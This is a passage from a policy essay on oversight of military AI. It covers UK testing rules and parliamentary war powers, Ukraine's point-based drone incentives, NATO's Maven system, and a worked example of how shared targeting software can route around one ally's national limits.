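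Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for measures such as mandatory testing and transparency about how the country uses military AI. The directive already requires a good deal of testing, but it is internal policy, and it describes itself as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams may adapt requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that the directive requires monitoring only "at an appropriate rate". A statute with fixed minimum tests would be harder for the ministry to adapt or postpone.

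Outsiders can discover some of the gaps through freedom-of-information requests. One request revealed that the UK Ministry of Defence doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify its output (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The directive tells staff to label documents made with AI, but it exempts common office tools when the risk is low. That exemption may be reasonable for a travel memo, but not for a paper advising a minister on which targets to permit.

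Parliament's formal role in decisions to use force is weak. The prime minister can send forces into combat under the royal prerogative, powers inherited from the Crown. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* explains that since 2011 governments have accepted a convention that the House of Commons should debate military action beforehand except in an emergency, but no law requires it. According to the Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?*, the convention worked in August 2013, when David Cameron lost a vote on intervening in Syria by 285 to 272 and accepted the result. But in April 2018 British forces struck Syrian chemical weapons sites without a vote, and in January 2024 they struck the Houthis in Yemen before Parliament had debated the action.

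The government stretched the idea of an emergency to cover the Houthi strikes, which had been under discussion for days. It could do so more easily for an automated operation that is over within an hour.

### Ukraine

Air Chief Marshal Richard Knighton, the head of Britain's armed forces, argues that the side that adopts technology faster will win, according to City AM's *UK defence chief*. Ukraine has had to act on that belief since 2022. A delay that seems prudent in Britain can get Ukrainian soldiers killed, so units often start using a system before the government approves it. Volunteers began developing Delta, battlefield-mapping software, years before the full-scale invasion, and soldiers already relied on it when the government formally adopted it in February 2023.

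The government has since built this direct relationship between units and manufacturers into policy. Drone units earn points for hits confirmed on video and spend them on equipment in an online market. In 2025 the government raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12. By adjusting these rewards, officials can change what hundreds of units try to hit without issuing orders, and the videos give them a record of the results.

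Points are a poor substitute for limits, however, because a crew that breaks off an attack when it sees a civilian earns none. Units also choose what to buy, and they will prefer a drone that hits more targets to one that requires permission more often. The ministry can keep a dangerous product out of the market, but a unit may have got it directly from the manufacturer. Nobody has published a count of AI systems that reached the front before any official reviewed them, so the size of the problem is unknown. Outsiders still can't tell, for example, whether anyone in government approved the reported "Terminator mode" test.

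Some checks have survived the war in Ukraine. Martial law ruled out national elections in 2025, but in July of that year, street protests and pressure from European governments forced the president and parliament to restore the independence of two anti-corruption agencies within days of removing it. In August the agencies announced that they had uncovered a scheme to inflate the price of drones and jamming equipment.

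Ukraine's choices also affect its partners. Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain became the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Ukrainian units collected that data under their own rules and incentives, so British officials need to check whether it suits British rules and incentives, as the British directive requires for foreign data.

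### NATO's shared system

On 25 March 2025 NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational headquarters, only six months after setting out what it needed. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting among the system's uses. The system became fully operational on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The American colonel in charge of the project says that NATO owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers. The system can run models from France's Mistral AI as well as America's Meta, which should make any one model easier to replace.

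Replacing Palantir itself would be harder. Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland has signed its own contract for Maven. Some countries may therefore depend on the same company both nationally and through the alliance. In Britain, some people openly worry about an American "kill switch". Tinline (2026) argues in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that the country can develop its own military AI while keeping both its autonomy and the American alliance.

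Allies that own software jointly can still decide separately on each strike. NATO's 32 members agree on a mission by consensus, but each government keeps ultimate authority over its own forces and can limit their use through national caveats. In coalition air campaigns, a country often posts an officer at headquarters, called a red card holder, who can refuse a target on its behalf.

### Two allies and one target list

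Suppose countries A and B fight under one alliance commander and share a list of 20 targets for the night (all the details are invented). A allows attacks on energy sites and lets its commanders risk up to ten civilian deaths per strike. B forbids attacks on energy sites and allows a risk of only two deaths. The list has five energy sites and five targets that exceed B's casualty limit, and two targets are in both groups. B's aircraft therefore can't attack

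5 + 5 − 2 = 8

of the targets. Each country has ten aircraft, and each aircraft can hit one target. The software gives A's aircraft the eight targets that B forbids and two others, and B's aircraft the remaining ten. The alliance hits all 20. B's limits changed which pilots went where, but didn't spare a single target.

They would have delayed a strike only if A had run out of aircraft. If B forbids *r* targets and A can hit *a* in a night, *r* − *a* targets must wait whenever *r* is larger than *a*. With 14 forbidden targets and capacity for 10, four would wait until the next night. Human planners have always been able to divide the work this way, but one of them might mention the pattern to B's liaison officer. Scheduling software would do it every night and report it only if somebody had set it to.

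One of the eight forbidden targets is an electrical substation. B's drone photographed it, the alliance's software proposed it as a target, the alliance commander approved it, and A's pilot takes off from a runway in B. A's government controls the decision to fire, because the pilot follows A's rules of engagement. B's government could refuse the use of the photograph and the runway, but only if someone asks it first. If a database only marks the substation as closed to B's aircraft, nobody has a reason to ask.

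B could extend its limits to everything it contributes. If six of the eight forbidden strikes needed its images or runways, it could hold up those six. NATO's system follows alliance standards for attaching security labels to data, but those labels cover who may see a file. B would need a label stating what allies may do with it, which would be hard to enforce once A's analysts had seen the image. A might also respond by sharing less of its own intelligence. Wei and Shu suggest that allies don't need identical AI models, only compatible ways to trace data, apply limits, keep logs and authorise action. That would help here if the common format could include a government's political limits.

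A veto also depends on the quality of the information behind it. In June 2015 Dutch jets in the American-led coalition against Islamic State struck a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had a red card holder, but a Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the country had relied too heavily on American information. The Dutch public learned only in 2019, from journalists, that its air force was responsible.

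Britain was in a position like B's during the Iran war. On 1 March 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer let American forces use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", namely to destroy Iranian missiles at source. On 20 March the government said this purpose covered sites used to attack shipping, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). When an MP asked whether Britain could refuse individual targets, the minister repeated the general purpose and declined to comment on foreign operations, as Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026) records. A question in May about whether the defence secretary reviewed target-level information before approving missions received a similar reply, according to Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2026).

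Operational secrecy is a fair reason not to discuss next week's targets, but a much weaker reason to refuse to say whether any British official checks them. Ministers may have examined every target or none. The backbench *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* would have required parliamentary approval, with some exemptions, for foreign use of British bases for armed conflict, but such bills rarely become law.

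### Which mechanisms travel

The mechanisms that help leaders control subordinates can work almost anywhere. Those that let other people control the leaders need protection from the leaders themselves:

| Mechanism | What it depends on | Would it work in China or Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area and targets, including technical locks | Leaders who want obedience and can set clear terms | Yes |
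| Testing, logs and incident reports | People who can report bad news without punishment | Partly |
| National limits within an alliance | Access to the information behind each target | Only if the stronger ally allows it |
| Legislative consent to war | Legislators who can safely vote no | On paper only |
| Outside investigation of strikes | A free press, independent courts or inspectors with access | No |
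| A supplier's public refusal | Courts and freedom to criticise the government | No |

In the second row, closed systems probably lose some control even by their own standards. A leader who punishes bad news will get incident reports that leave out problems, and such a report on a faulty targeting program is worse than no report. Automatic logs help because a nervous officer can't easily leave things out of them, but someone still has to read them and tell the leader what they show.

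Elections, courts and journalism also check governments in different ways. Voters can replace a government that accepts too many civilian deaths, but only if they know about the deaths, which they often learn about from reporters. Courts can order a government to follow its own rules, but American and British judges rarely intervene in military operations. Ukraine kept some useful checks during a year without elections, whereas Britain's elected MPs couldn't find out whether their government reviewed American targets.

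There is too little public evidence to judge how well control of military AI works in China and Russia. Journal articles show what Chinese experts discuss, but not what the commission has ordered or whether commissars examine the settings of targeting software. In Russia, it is unclear who, if anyone, above the operators approved the use of autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia. A lack of reported failures proves little in either country, because the people who would report them could go to prison. If a Chinese strike went wrong as the one in Minab did, the public might never hear of it, so counting known mistakes would make the more secretive force look safer.
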